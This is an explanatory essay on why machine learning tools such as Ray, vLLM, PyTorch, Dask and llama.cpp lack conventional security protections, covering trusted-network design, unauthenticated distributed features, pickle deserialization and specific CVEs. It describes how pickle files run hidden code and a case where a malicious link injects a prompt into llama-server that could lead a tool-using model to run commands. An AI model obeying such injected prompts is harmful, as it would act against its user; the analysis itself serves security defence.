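# Why machine learning tooling lags conventional security practice

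## What machine learning tools do differently from other software

Machine learning tooling is the software people use to build, train, store and run machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Most of the widely used tools are open source and have a Python interface, and anyone can install them in a few minutes. Many lack protections that security engineers treat as routine in other software. Some accept commands over a network without a login, and some run code hidden in the files they load. The maintainer, the person or organisation that develops and releases the software, often supplies instructions but leaves protection to the operator, the person or organisation that installs and runs it.

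The maintainers are often open about this. Ray's *Security* warns that anyone who can reach certain network ports of Ray, a popular tool for spreading Python programs over many machines, can run any code they like on those machines. This would be an emergency in an online shop, but it follows from Ray's purpose, and people disagree about whether to call it a defect and how it came to be normal.

### The path of a model

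A company might want a language model to sort its customer complaints. Its developer starts in a notebook, a document that opens in a web browser, using a program such as Jupyter, the best known of its kind. The developer types a few lines of Python, a program connected to the page runs them, and the result appears underneath. The code in the notebook calls PyTorch, a library for the arithmetic of neural networks.

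One machine soon becomes too slow, so the work moves to a training cluster, a group of machines that share one job. Ray splits the Python work among them. Kubernetes, which is also common outside machine learning, starts programs on the machines and restarts those that fail, and KubeRay lets Kubernetes manage Ray. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes PyTorch, AI models, Ray and Kubernetes together as the emerging open-source standard for AI in production. It has accepted KubeRay into its sandbox, the tier for experimental projects, according to InfoQ's *CNCF Accepts KubeRay as a Sandbox Project* (2026). Ray includes a dashboard and a job submission service, both of which give complete access to the cluster and its hardware.

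When training ends, the developer saves the model to a file made up mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusted. PyTorch's traditional format builds on pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. Loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of their layout. The developer may then upload the file to a model hub, a website from which other people download models. Hugging Face runs the best-known one.

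Finally, somebody loads the file into an inference server, such as the widely used vLLM, which holds a trained model and answers requests to it over a network. Documentation from the software company Red Hat shows how to do this with one command that names a model on Hugging Face and serves it on a network port.

Tools at the end of this path are built on tools from the middle of it and inherit their security assumptions. To spread a large model across several machines, vLLM relies on PyTorch and can also use Ray. In vLLM's *Security*, the maintainers say they treat a whole Ray cluster as one zone of trust, so anyone who can run code anywhere in it counts as fully trusted.

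### The basic security terms

The open-source vulnerability database OSV describes a flaw in how vLLM handles messages between machines. When vLLM runs on several machines, they send each other control messages as strings of bytes. The receiving program rebuilds Python objects from these bytes, a process called deserialization. In the affected service, an attacker could send specially made bytes and take control of the server. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs chosen code on someone else's machine over the network, with access to whatever files, passwords and processors the program could use.

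The maintainers had meant the service for a private network only. A trust boundary is the line across which a program must check what it receives because the sender may be hostile, and they had drawn theirs around that network. The operator supplied a private address for this purpose, but the underlying PyTorch component listened on all the machine's network connections regardless of the address given. One can locate the fault in either the open port or the unsafe deserialization of messages, since each would have done much less harm without the other.

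Known flaws usually receive an entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each CVE has its own identifier, so maintainers, operators and scanning tools can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2025-62593, for example, is a flaw in Ray with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers for testing. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that visiting a malicious website could be enough for an attack, because the site could use the developer's browser to reach the copy of Ray on the same machine. Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers, but the check missed Firefox and Safari. The flaw became public in November 2025, and Ray 2.52.0 fixed it. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal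 agencies three days to act.

In that case, the attacker reached Ray through the browser, although nobody had exposed Ray to the internet in the ordinary sense. This counts against treating a personal computer as a private network. However, a CVE alone does not settle whether a behaviour is a defect, because a maintainer can dispute the entry.

### What conventional practice asks for

The *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a good document for defining "conventional security practice", which is otherwise a broad term. NIST published it in February 2022, drawing on established guidance from industry and elsewhere. A draft successor, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on reliable updates. NIST planned to finalize the draft by 31 March 2026, according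 to its presentation on it, but the April 2026 revision of NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1 as the final version.

NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist, and it expects software producers to weigh risk, cost and feasibility. Still, seven items cover most of what a security engineer would look for first:

- **A written threat model.** The maintainers set down who might attack, by what route, and what the design does about it.
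- **Authentication and encryption by default.** The program demands proof of identity and protects its traffic unless somebody deliberately switches this off. NIST's wording is broader and asks for secure defaults in general, meaning settings that are safe as shipped.
- **Least privilege.** Each person and program gets only the access the job requires. NIST spells this out for code stores and developers' machines, and engineers apply the same rule to running software.
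- **Safe parsing of untrusted input.** The program validates whatever comes from outside, and its authors avoid functions known to be unsafe.
- **Code review.** A second person, an automated tool or both examine the source code for flaws.
- **Dependency tracking.** The maintainers know which third-party components each release contains and check them for known vulnerabilities.
- **A process for reporting and fixing flaws.** Outsiders know where to send a report, and the maintainers investigate it, publish advice and look for the root cause.

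NIST's definition of a vulnerability includes coding errors and also weaknesses that come from configuration settings and "incorrect trust assumptions". Under that definition, a missing login in a machine learning tool can be a vulnerability even if all the code works as intended. The security company VulnCheck applied the same reasoning to Ray 2.52.0, which offered a login but left it off by default. VulnCheck recorded that default as a flaw in its own right, with a severity of 9.3.

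Much ordinary software misses this standard too. NIST observes that few established software development models address security in detail, so the practices have to be added afterwards. The framework also suits a company with a security budget better than a handful of volunteers, and NIST is still only considering a baseline for open-source projects. Its supplement for generative AI, finalised in July 2024, adds practices for developing models and leaves the general ones in force. When machine learning tools fall short of the checklist, they therefore fall short of good practice, but this doesn't show whether they are further from it than comparable software.

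### A web application and a model server compared

An online shop built with Django, a popular Python web framework, has some things in common with a company that runs vLLM on its own machines and uses Ray to spread the load. Both systems answer requests over a network and depend on large amounts of open-source code. The main difference is who their developers expect to use them. The shop's developers know from the first day that strangers will visit, and the software lets visitors fill in forms but never submit programs, whereas Ray is designed for users to submit programs.

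The difference shows most plainly in authentication. Django comes with user accounts and a login system, though the developer must still decide which pages need them. On vLLM, the operator can set an API key, a secret that clients include in their requests. Red Hat describes the key as basic protection that production systems should supplement with encryption. The key covers only addresses under certain prefixes. According to vLLM's guide, other addresses on the same server can be used without it, including one that runs the same model as the protected addresses, one that pauses the service and one that updates the model's weights. The maintainers therefore advise operators to put a reverse proxy in front of the server, a separate program that passes on only the requests the operator has chosen to allow. Unprotected administration pages are a familiar problem in web applications too, but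 they usually result from a mistake by whoever built the site, whereas the vLLM gaps are part of the product as shipped and its maintainers list them.

Ray had even less until recently. The open-source version had never enforced authentication between a browser and the dashboard or programming interface, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, a post on the blog of Anyscale, the company behind Ray. Version 2.52.0 added an optional token, a shared secret that works much like a password. Under the rollout that Ray's maintainers describe, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Even with the 2.59 default, a developer who starts a local cluster from the command line before creating a token gets a warning and a cluster that requires no login. Some operators get more protection from a supplier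 such as Red Hat, which sells a platform that applies Ray's recommended network restrictions by default.

The shop and vLLM differ less in encryption than in access control. The shop encrypts traffic between the customer's browser and its server, but many shops send traffic from server to database unencrypted across a private network. vLLM's machines also exchange unencrypted messages, and the operator is supposed to isolate them. An intruder who gets inside the shop's network still needs a password for a well-run database, but PyTorch's distributed features, which vLLM depends on, accept connections from anywhere without checks. PyTorch's developers left out authorization for the sake of performance.

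Machine learning tools are weakest at enforcing least privilege. Several teams can share a Ray cluster, but Ray does not isolate their jobs from one another, and its maintainers recommend separate clusters for anyone who needs isolation. In deployments across several machines, vLLM's main process can also pass nearly all its environment variables to the worker machines through Ray. These variables often include passwords for cloud storage and similar services. Operators can exclude specific variables, but only if they know to do so. By contrast, a shop's developers can give the program that displays products a database account that cannot read payment records, although many do not.

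vLLM checks input most strictly where its maintainers expect it to come from strangers. It rejects oversized images and audio before they can exhaust the machine's memory, as a good web application would. But it loads files from its own cache directory without verifying them, and some of those files are in formats that can run code. Like web applications, vLLM is vulnerable if users can supply a link for the server to fetch, because a hostile user can supply one that points to an internal system. Operators can restrict which sites the server may contact, a precaution web developers also have to take.

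The remaining items separate the two less clearly. Django and vLLM are both developed in public, where reviewers can examine proposed changes. Ray and vLLM arguably document their threat models better than the average web application does. Ray's documentation assigns duties to developers and to the providers of their computing platforms, and vLLM's describes what an attacker could do with each kind of unprotected address. vLLM also leaves several dangerous features off by default, including its development addresses and the loading of model add-ons while the server is running.

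Dependencies can bring ordinary web flaws into a model server. The vulnerability CVE-2026-48746 let callers use vLLM without the API key in every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 (OSV, 2026). It arose from the way Python web servers interact with the Starlette web framework, all of which are general-purpose software.

vLLM's maintainers also publish flaws and usually repair them, but not always. In OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, they disclosed a serious flaw in an older engine and explained why they would leave it in place: the engine was already off by default, few people were likely to use the affected setup, and a fix would have required extensive changes. They told remaining users to rely on a secure network. Maintainers of ordinary software abandon old code for similar reasons, so the decision is less unusual than the advice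 that went with it.

### Six explanations

Six explanations compete to account for this pattern:

1. The tools are sound inside a trusted network, and the trouble starts when operators put them somewhere else. This rests on the trusted-network assumption, the design premise that anyone able to reach a program may command it.
2. Python and pickle are the root cause, because they make it easy for data to carry code.
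3. Research culture and the speed of releases reward new features over protection.
4. The stack of dependencies has grown too large for anyone to secure.
5. Ordinary security tools cannot see the problems, so nobody gets the usual warning.
6. Every young software ecosystem goes through such a phase and then grows out of it.

These can all be true, and a single flaw can be evidence for several. In the case of vLLM's message-passing flaw, the maintainers assumed the network was private, the service rebuilt Python objects from untrusted bytes, and a dependency opened a port that the operator had reason to think was closed.

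## The view that the tools are sound inside a trusted network

On the first explanation, a missing login is a reasonable design choice. People install cluster software to run the code they send it, so if it runs a stranger's code, whoever set up the network is at fault for letting the stranger connect. Fugue's *RPC Security Guide* states this view unusually plainly. Fugue is a Python tool that passes work to clusters, and its maintainers say that running code from incoming messages is intentional. In their view, security depends on who can send those messages, and they rely on firewalls and private networks to ensure that only the cluster's own machines can.

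### Origins in scientific computing

This arrangement is older than most machine learning software. Since the 1990s, scientists have run large simulations on clusters using the Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for exchanging data between parts of a program that run on different machines. A researcher logs in to the cluster and submits a job to a scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns machines to them. A firewall keeps outsiders away from those machines. The job's processes accept one another's messages without checking who sent them, because the scheduler started all of them for the same user.

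*CryptMPI* (Naser, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes trusted local clusters with no outside access, where people took security for granted. Users logged in to the cluster, so individual programs could run without their own login.

Distributed machine learning borrowed a good deal from MPI. PyTorch numbers its processes by "rank", as MPI does, and can use MPI to carry its messages. The two also share a trust model. Dask is a popular tool for spreading Python data analysis over many machines, and its *Limitations* page tells users to host workers only on networks they trust, adding that this is standard among distributed computing frameworks. That seems to be right. In the deep learning framework MXNet, servers run code from workers without checking it, and Apache MXNet's *Reporting a security vulnerability* recommends a private cloud network. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, a widely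 used prediction library, likewise asks users to make sure that nobody hostile controls the network.

### How a training job starts

Suppose a team trains a model with PyTorch on four machines, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The job goes roughly like this:

1. A scheduler or a launch command starts the same program 32 times, once per GPU. It gives each copy its own number, the total count, and the address and port of one coordinating machine.
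2. On the coordinating machine, PyTorch opens a small shared table called a TCPStore.
3. Every process connects to the table, writes down the address where the others can reach it, and reads their addresses.
4. The processes open direct connections to one another.
5. Each process works through its own share of the training examples and calculates how the model's weights should change. All 32 then combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every process with the same average. They update their copies of the model and move on to the next batch.

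The fifth step can repeat hundreds of thousands of times, and no process ever has to prove that it belongs to the job. PyTorch also lets one process call a function on another, and again the caller only needs to be able to connect. vLLM similarly uses PyTorch's distributed features to serve a model. vLLM's *Security Guide* lists the machine itself as the default coordinating address for one such mode, so an operator who wants to add machines must replace it with an address other computers can reach.

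Speed is the most obvious reason to leave out authentication and encryption. All the processes wait for the slowest one at each all-reduce, so even a small delay recurs at every step. On fast networks the data can also travel directly from one GPU's memory to another's, and encrypting it in software would mean routing it through the main processor again.

Another difficulty is that processes need a secret to recognise one another, and somebody has to deliver it to every machine. According to Dask's *TLS/SSL*, its optional encryption requires every scheduler, worker and client to have a certificate, a matching private key, and the certificate of the authority that signed the certificates. Someone who only wants to try a tool for an afternoon may well give up at this point.

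Because the software is designed to let every legitimate user run any code, a login controls who can use it but does little to limit what they can do.

An open port is dangerous on a tool built to run any code it receives, so it is still worth restricting who can send it code. The tool's purpose doesn't require an open port, and some tools of this kind restrict access by default. IPython Parallel lets a user run arbitrary Python on many machines. By default, its controller listens only for programs on its own machine and creates a random 128-bit key, which it stores in a file that only the owner can read. The processes sign their messages with the key and ignore any message without a valid signature. To add other machines, the user copies the file to them and, in the standard set-up, connects through an encrypted tunnel. The maintainers warn that signing doesn't keep messages private, and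 they offer encryption as an option. Octave, a free program for numerical computing, has a parallel server that also runs any command it receives. According to Octave's *Security considerations*, the server starts with both authentication and encryption switched on.

### What encryption costs

The argument from speed has better evidence. Naser and colleagues measured the simplest way to encrypt MPI traffic, which is to encrypt each whole message before sending it. On a 40-gigabit InfiniBand network, a fast type common in scientific clusters, throughput for one-megabyte messages fell from 3.0 to 1.2 gigabytes per second. They also tried IPSec, a standard protocol that encrypts traffic below the level of MPI. On 10-gigabit Ethernet, it reached only about a third of the network's throughput, and running four transfers at once did not raise the total.

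*Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) reports overhead of the same order. For two-megabyte messages on Ethernet, the fastest of three encryption libraries added 78.3% overhead, and another added nearly 400%.

Anyone paying for a large cluster would be reluctant to accept such losses, but they are close to a worst case. Encryption added much less overhead when messages were short, or when many transfers ran at once on a multicore machine. Naser and colleagues also reduced the overhead for large messages by splitting them into pieces and encrypting these on several cores while earlier pieces were being sent. The figures also cover only sending messages, whereas a training job spends time computing too. However, they date from 2020, and Naser and colleagues expected the gap between single-core encryption speed and network speed to be much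 wider at 100 gigabits per second. Dask's maintainers say that encryption is fast on recent processors, but that the overhead may still matter for very large transfers over very fast links.

The measurements support leaving out encryption on the fastest networks, but they provide almost no support for leaving out authentication. A process can prove its identity once, when it connects, and then send its data unencrypted. An intruder who could intercept the traffic might still read or alter it, but another machine could no longer simply connect and submit code. The maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's older machine learning library, nevertheless give performance as the reason for leaving out both encryption and authentication.

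### What the maintainers promise and disclaim

The PyTorch and TensorFlow warnings have nearly identical wording. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, describes the distributed features as "intended for internal communication only". These features send messages unencrypted and run work from any machine that connects, so anyone on the network can run code with the privileges of the person who started PyTorch. The policy adds that nothing in this part of it counts as a vulnerability, though the maintainers promise to investigate all legitimate reports. Debian, a major Linux distribution, has accepted this position. Its *CVE-2024-48063* entry calls one report of code execution through the distributed features a "non issue" because PyTorch documents the feature for internal use only.

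TensorFlow's maintainers say the same of their own server, and they also treat a flaw as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe. Those uses include processing untrusted files in eight formats, among them PNG images and WAV audio. But where several customers share one TensorFlow system, the operator must design the barriers between them. The maintainers don't count it as a vulnerability if those barriers are missing or if one customer's model brings down the whole server.

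The warnings have changed over time. An earlier version of TensorFlow's policy stated that users "must isolate the network" around a cluster and referred them to cloud providers' instructions. The current text on the server describes the danger but no longer includes that requirement. PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, the policy shipped with version 1.13.1, was a few lines on how to report a flaw and did not mention distributed features, so an operator who read only that policy would not have learned that the software relied on a trusted network.

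Dask does not authenticate or encrypt connections by default, but operators can switch to TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. Every machine must then present a valid certificate, and nobody can turn that check off. Operators can also set Dask to refuse unencrypted connections. A single function call creates temporary keys for a whole cluster, which removes much of the work that makes certificates unpopular.

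llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, carries the bluntest warning. Its RPC (remote procedure call) server lets one computer use the processors of others, splitting the model among them in proportion to their memory. In the instructions, the maintainers call the server a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and tell users never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025) added a similar warning to the project's security policy in April 2025. That warning also covers llama-server, which answers requests over the web.

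llama.cpp's *Security Policy* is less clear about which reports the maintainers will accept. As of early 2026, they accepted reports of some flaws in llama-server, but not of flaws in its web page or experimental features, or of bugs that only let someone make it unavailable. The maintainers are volunteers who work on a reasonable-effort basis, and in January 2026 they deliberately narrowed what they consider a vulnerability. In *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, Rohlf (2025) tested the RPC server for flaws and noted that the maintainers had stopped issuing advisories for it. Rohlf agreed with them that nobody should put it on a public network until they had substantially improved it.

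The maintainers still repair some of the RPC server's flaws. They patched one, recorded by Red Hat (2026), that let anyone who could reach the RPC port take over the server without logging in. Another report described a way to trigger a failure in the server remotely, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-86317*, the GitHub issue closed automatically because of inactivity. An operator who relies on the RPC server, even inside a private network, therefore can't assume that the maintainers will fix a given flaw.

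These documents are candid, but they include no test of whether a particular network deserves trust.

### From a laptop to a shared network

A hospital analyst might start by using Dask on a laptop to study patient records. Dask starts a scheduler and a few workers, which only need to exchange messages with one another, so they should listen on localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach.

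The assumption has failed even in this simple case. NVD's *CVE-2021-42343* (2021), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that workers in Dask versions up to 2021.09.1 mistakenly listened on the machine's external network connections. The advisory, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, adds that users behind a standard firewall should not be affected. This supports the maintainers' view, since the network protected users when the software did not. But a laptop without a firewall would not have had that protection on a conference's wireless network.

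When the records no longer fit on the laptop, the analyst moves to a cloud network that several departments share. The scheduler now has to accept connections from other machines. The easy way to do this is to listen on all the machine's network interfaces, including any that face other departments or the internet. Under Dask's default settings, anyone who can reach the scheduler's port can run Python code on the workers.

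Dask Cloudprovider, an add-on that rents and sets up the machines, often gives the scheduler and its dashboard a public internet address by default. Its maintainers say this gets new users running quickly but may be a risk in the long term, and they recommend turning it off. On four cloud services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the add-on also turns on certificates and encryption by default. It creates temporary keys and passes them to each machine in its startup script, so delivering the keys is not a serious obstacle when one program starts all the machines.

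The analyst may prefer to set up the cluster by hand, using containers, which run programs apart from the rest of the machine. Each container has its own localhost, and a scheduler that listens only there is unreachable from outside the container. The analyst therefore makes it listen on all of the container's interfaces and "publishes" the port, which connects it to a port on the host machine. Docker, the best-known container program, publishes ports on all the host's addresses by default. Its forwarding rules can also bypass a firewall set up with Ubuntu's standard tool, so the analyst may believe that the port is blocked when it isn't.

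A firewall around the whole cloud network might still block connections from the internet, but it doesn't help if an attacker breaks into another department's outdated web server, which is already inside the network. Without certificates, the scheduler can't distinguish the web server's requests from the analyst's. The attacker can then use the workers to read the patient records and any passwords the workers hold for other systems.

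An attacker can also get in through the analyst's browser, even on the original laptop. OSV's *GHSA-c336-7962-wfj2* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious link run code through the Dask dashboard and Jupyter on the user's own machine. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link while running Jupyter Lab, Dask and an add-on connecting them, with Jupyter and Dask on their default ports. OSV rates the flaw moderate, at 5.3 out of 10, and Dask fixed it in version 2026.1.0. Like the browser attack on Ray, it did not require the user to open any port to the internet.

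A login would not reliably stop attacks that go through a user's browser, because the browser may already be logged in. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, found that a malicious link could make llama-server's web page submit a message of the attacker's choice to the language model. If the user had given the model tools and let them run without confirmation, the message could lead it to run commands on the computer. Corona points out that an API key does not prevent this when the user has already entered it in the browser.

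### Zero trust and the case for isolation

Zero trust rejects the trusted-network assumption. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, sets out the principle, and its central idea is that "network location alone does not imply trust". The main reason is that once attackers get past an outer defence, nothing hinders their movement from machine to machine, as happened in the web server example. An organisation should therefore behave as if an attacker were already on its network, by authenticating all connections and encrypting all traffic. It should also apply least privilege, and permission to use one system should not carry over to another.

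Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass through one security check and everyone near the gates is then trusted equally. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible. PyTorch's distributed features, Dask's default connections and llama.cpp's RPC server all fall short of this standard, since each trusts anyone who can reach it.

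The maintainers can reply that isolating the network takes less work and protects better than adding a login to every tool. One private network protects all the programs inside it, including those whose maintainers will never add a login, without the overhead of encrypting each message between workers. It also protects against undiscovered flaws. Login code has bugs too, as the bypass of vLLM's API key showed, and a stranger has to reach the server to exploit them.

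I find much of this reply persuasive, and Rose and colleagues would partly agree with it. They describe their principles as an ideal that organisations may not fully achieve, and they expect most organisations to mix zero trust with older defences. One design they accept is micro-segmentation, in which a gateway guards a single machine or a small group of related ones. A cluster that serves one team, behind a gateway that checks each user, fits this design fairly well. It also resembles the scientific cluster that the tools grew out of. Fugue's maintainers come close to recommending this arrangement when they tell operators to give each team its own cluster.

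The reply doesn't work for the hospital's shared network, where the trusted zone includes every department's machines. Isolation is easy for an organisation with network engineers but much harder for an analyst working alone, who may not know which machines can reach the scheduler. An operator can also combine isolation with authentication. A gateway can keep strangers out while workers identify themselves with keys that the launcher has already given them, and the bulk data can still travel unencrypted where encryption would slow it too much.

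Some maintainers still rely on a trusted network but have made it harder to expose a server by accident. An older version of llama.cpp's instructions shows the RPC server starting on all network interfaces. In newer instructions it starts on localhost, so the operator has to act before other machines can connect. The maintainers of distcc, a tool outside machine learning that splits compiling work across machines, went further. Anyone who can connect to a distcc server can run commands on it, and somebody wrote a program to attack unprotected servers. Encrypted connections would be much slower, according to distcc's security notes. Instead, since version 3.0, the server has not started until the operator specifies who may connect.

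## The view that Python and pickle are the root cause

The second explanation, that Python and pickle make the insecure design the easy one, is most convincing when someone downloads a malicious model and opens it. Network isolation does little in that case, because the user has brought the file inside the firewall. Pickle lets a developer save almost any object with one line of code and load it with another. Safer methods take more work, so people in a hurry choose pickle despite the risk of hidden code in a file. Developers who need to send objects between machines are drawn to pickle for the same reason, as vLLM's message-passing flaw showed.

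### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file contains instructions for building an object, whereas most storage formats describe data and leave the loading program to decide what to build from it. Python carries out these instructions on a small virtual machine, a program that behaves like a simple computer. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) describes the machine's main part, a stack where instructions add and remove values at the top, and the numbered slots that hold values for later instructions.

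Suppose a researcher has defined a class called Settings. A class is a template for making objects, and this one makes objects that hold the choices for a training run. The researcher saves one with a learning rate of 0.001 and 12 layers. The file contains the name of the class and the two labelled values, but none of the code that defines the class. Loading it takes roughly five steps:

1. The machine reads the name, imports the class from the researcher's code and puts it on the stack.
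2. It uses the class to create an empty object.
3. It puts the labels and values on the stack and gathers them into a dictionary, Python's structure for labelled values.
4. It copies the contents of the dictionary into the empty object.
5. It stops and returns the object at the top of the stack.

This file does no harm, but the name in the first step comes from the file. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the loader will by default import any class or function that a file names. Another instruction takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Honest developers need this instruction because rebuilding a model's weights may require a special function. The developer writes a method called `__reduce__`, which supplies the function and its arguments when Python saves the object. An attacker can use the same instruction by writing a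 file that names a function for running operating system commands, which the machine will then call.

According to *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, pickle's virtual machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It can still be dangerous because it can call ordinary Python code, which has all of these. Even importing a module can be enough to do harm, since Python runs a module's code when it imports it.

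Any code in the file runs during loading, before a developer can check that the result is a Settings object with sensible values. The programming blog Made of Bugs (2011) gives an example of a server that received login tokens as pickles. The server rebuilt each token before checking its signature, so an attacker without a valid signature could still run code by sending a token. Slaviero advises verifying the signature before loading anything.

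A malicious pickle file can run its code and still return the object the developer expected, so the result may pass every check. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes a variant in which the code alters the model during loading, harming the people who later use it.

### Why researchers chose it

Pickle comes with Python and doesn't require a schema, a description of the data's structure written in advance. *Pickle's nine flaws* concedes that not needing a schema makes pickle very convenient. After bad experiences with a C++ equivalent, Sangaline (2017) wrote in *Dangerous Pickles* that pickle "pretty much Just Works". JSON, a common text format for exchanging data, is much safer, but by default it handles only basic types such as text, numbers and lists. To store a custom object in JSON, a researcher would have to write code to convert it to those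 types and back.

Pickle also suits the way researchers work. They can save the state of a long training run, stop it and resume later. They also change their code constantly, and because a pickle doesn't store a class's code, they can fix a bug or add a method and still load an object they saved last month. But loading fails if somebody has renamed the class or moved it to another module, and Python's documentation suggests storing a version number in objects that have to outlast many changes to the class.

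None of this is careless when researchers load only files they saved themselves, but it becomes risky when they send the files to other people. By 2021, PyTorch could already extract a model's weights into a dictionary, which Trail of Bits thought would convert easily to JSON. This was only a partial alternative because, unlike with a pickle of the whole model, the recipient would need a separate description of the model's structure, including the number and type of its layers.

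### Other ways for data to carry code

Supporters of this explanation see pickle as one case of a wider habit of running data as code. Python's `eval` function, for example, runs text as Python code. A developer might use it to turn a line in a configuration file, such as a list of layer sizes, into a Python list. Anyone who can edit that line can then run their own code.

Pickle once used `eval` to rebuild text strings, after checking that each was properly quoted. In *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, a discussion on Python's bug tracker, one participant compared this to keeping "a vat of cyanide in your child's bedroom" and relying on the locks.

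*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) names H5 and TorchScript as other model formats that can trigger code during loading. A model on Hugging Face can also run code even if its weights are stored in a safe format. Some models contain components that Hugging Face's loading library, transformers, lacks, such as a new way of tracking word order, so their developers upload Python files that define these components. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, the library downloads the files and runs them with all the user's privileges.

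Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, used tags and file names to find repositories with custom code. They counted 36,697 on Hugging Face, 1.74% of the total. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, another model hub, and all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub had custom code. Hugging Face's share is small, but some of these models are very well known, including DeepSeek-R1, which the study gives as an example.

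They then worked out which of the Python files could run during loading and searched those files for risky patterns. One tool, Semgrep, flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories. Its findings included 494 uses of `eval` and 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch. Templates were a smaller problem. Another tool, Bandit, found 56 cases in which developers had configured a template system so that text inserted into a web page could contain a script.

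These figures only moderately support the claim about habits. Semgrep flagged fewer than 5% of the repositories with custom code, and a risky pattern is not necessarily exploitable. A search for known malware mostly matched harmless file formats. A malicious author does not need `eval`, because the user has already agreed to run the author's code. The risky patterns matter more when an honest author's code handles input from someone else.

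Users also have to turn on an option before the library loads custom code, which they don't have to do for an ordinary pickle. That is a secure default, but it works only if people understand the option. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 discussions among developers and found that many did not. Some thought it only allowed the library to read a model's metadata, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. Developers who did understand it sometimes copied and edited a model's files by hand to avoid turning it on.

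### Two decades of warnings

People knew about the danger long before machine learning made pickle files common. In *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module*, Epler (2002) wrote that programmers had generally always assumed a specially made pickle could run code. Python's developers had tried to prevent this in version 2.2 by requiring a class to be marked safe before pickle would call its constructor, the code that sets up a new object. *3.14.6 Security*, a section of the Python 2.2 manual, also warned against loading data of doubtful origin and suggested customising the loader.

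In *new features for 2.3?*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, pickle's author admitted to not having written it with safety in mind. Python's developers removed all the safety checks in version 2.3 and replaced them with a warning. They explained that the checks gave "a false sense of security", because bugs made them easy to get around and nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that they worked. This was honest, but users' safety now depended on whether they read and followed the warning.

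For *Sour Pickles*, Slaviero searched public Python code and found several programs made vulnerable by their use of pickle. One was PyTables, a package for managing large scientific datasets. In some circumstances it treated the title of a new table as a pickle, so a website that let visitors name tables could also have let them run code. The PyTables documentation did not mention this. Slaviero called the survey brief and looked only for obvious flaws, so it does not measure how common such programs were.

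The warnings became blunter. In *Pickles are for Delis, not Software*, Gaynor told a Python conference about pickle's consequences for security and maintenance. The Python Wiki's *Pickle* page gives "Of course not" as the answer to whether to use it.

In 2021 Trail of Bits applied the warning to machine learning and released Fickling, a tool that works out what a pickle file would do without running it and shows the equivalent Python. It also reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub, who replied within two days. They said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for establishing where a model came from and whether to trust it. They vetted the models on PyTorch Hub for quality and usefulness but did not carefully audit the code.

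This reply follows the approach maintainers have taken since Python 2.3, which is to document the danger and leave users to avoid it. The warnings have done little to change practice, partly because, as Lincoln Loop's *Playing with Pickle Security* points out, programmers rarely consult the manual every time they use a module and can easily mistake pickle for any other storage format. Someone who downloads a model is even less likely to see the warning, because PyTorch can pack the pickle inside an archive and open it with its own loading function, so the user may never come across the word "pickle". Trail of Bits adds that many users have no background in computer science.

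The advice was also hard to follow. "Only unpickle data you trust" works for a file from a colleague, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a stranger's model. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk was acceptable when machine learning was young, but not once sharing models became central to the field. By then, many published models and the libraries that loaded them depended on pickle. Giving it up would have meant converting files and rewriting code, while people could ignore the warning without consequence until an attack.

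### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues measured pickle's use on Hugging Face at ten points from 2023 to March 2025. They included repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified model formats from file extensions. In the last measurement, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Over the two years, monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

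The download figure is less alarming than it looks, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also contained a safetensors version, and so do not show that anyone loaded the pickle. People who convert a model often keep the old file for compatibility. The more useful figure is the number of downloads from repositories with pickle models and no safer version, which was still more than 400 million a month. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

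*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a much lower share. It examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). It used Hugging Face's scan results where these existed and checked the remaining suspected files separately. One pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

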